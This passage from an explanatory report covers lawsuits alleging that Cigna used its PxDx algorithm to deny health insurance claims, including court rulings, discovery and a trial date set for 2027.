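Proving in court that software was involved is also difficult. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers in several such cases have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims. Cigna argued similarly about three of the California plaintiffs, and according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge agreed that they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

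Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the same ruling, in March 2025, let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), but let the plaintiffs amend them.

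No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August 2026 for Cigna and the two remaining named plaintiffs, states that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties are sharing witnesses with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The California court has set the trial for 30 November 2027.
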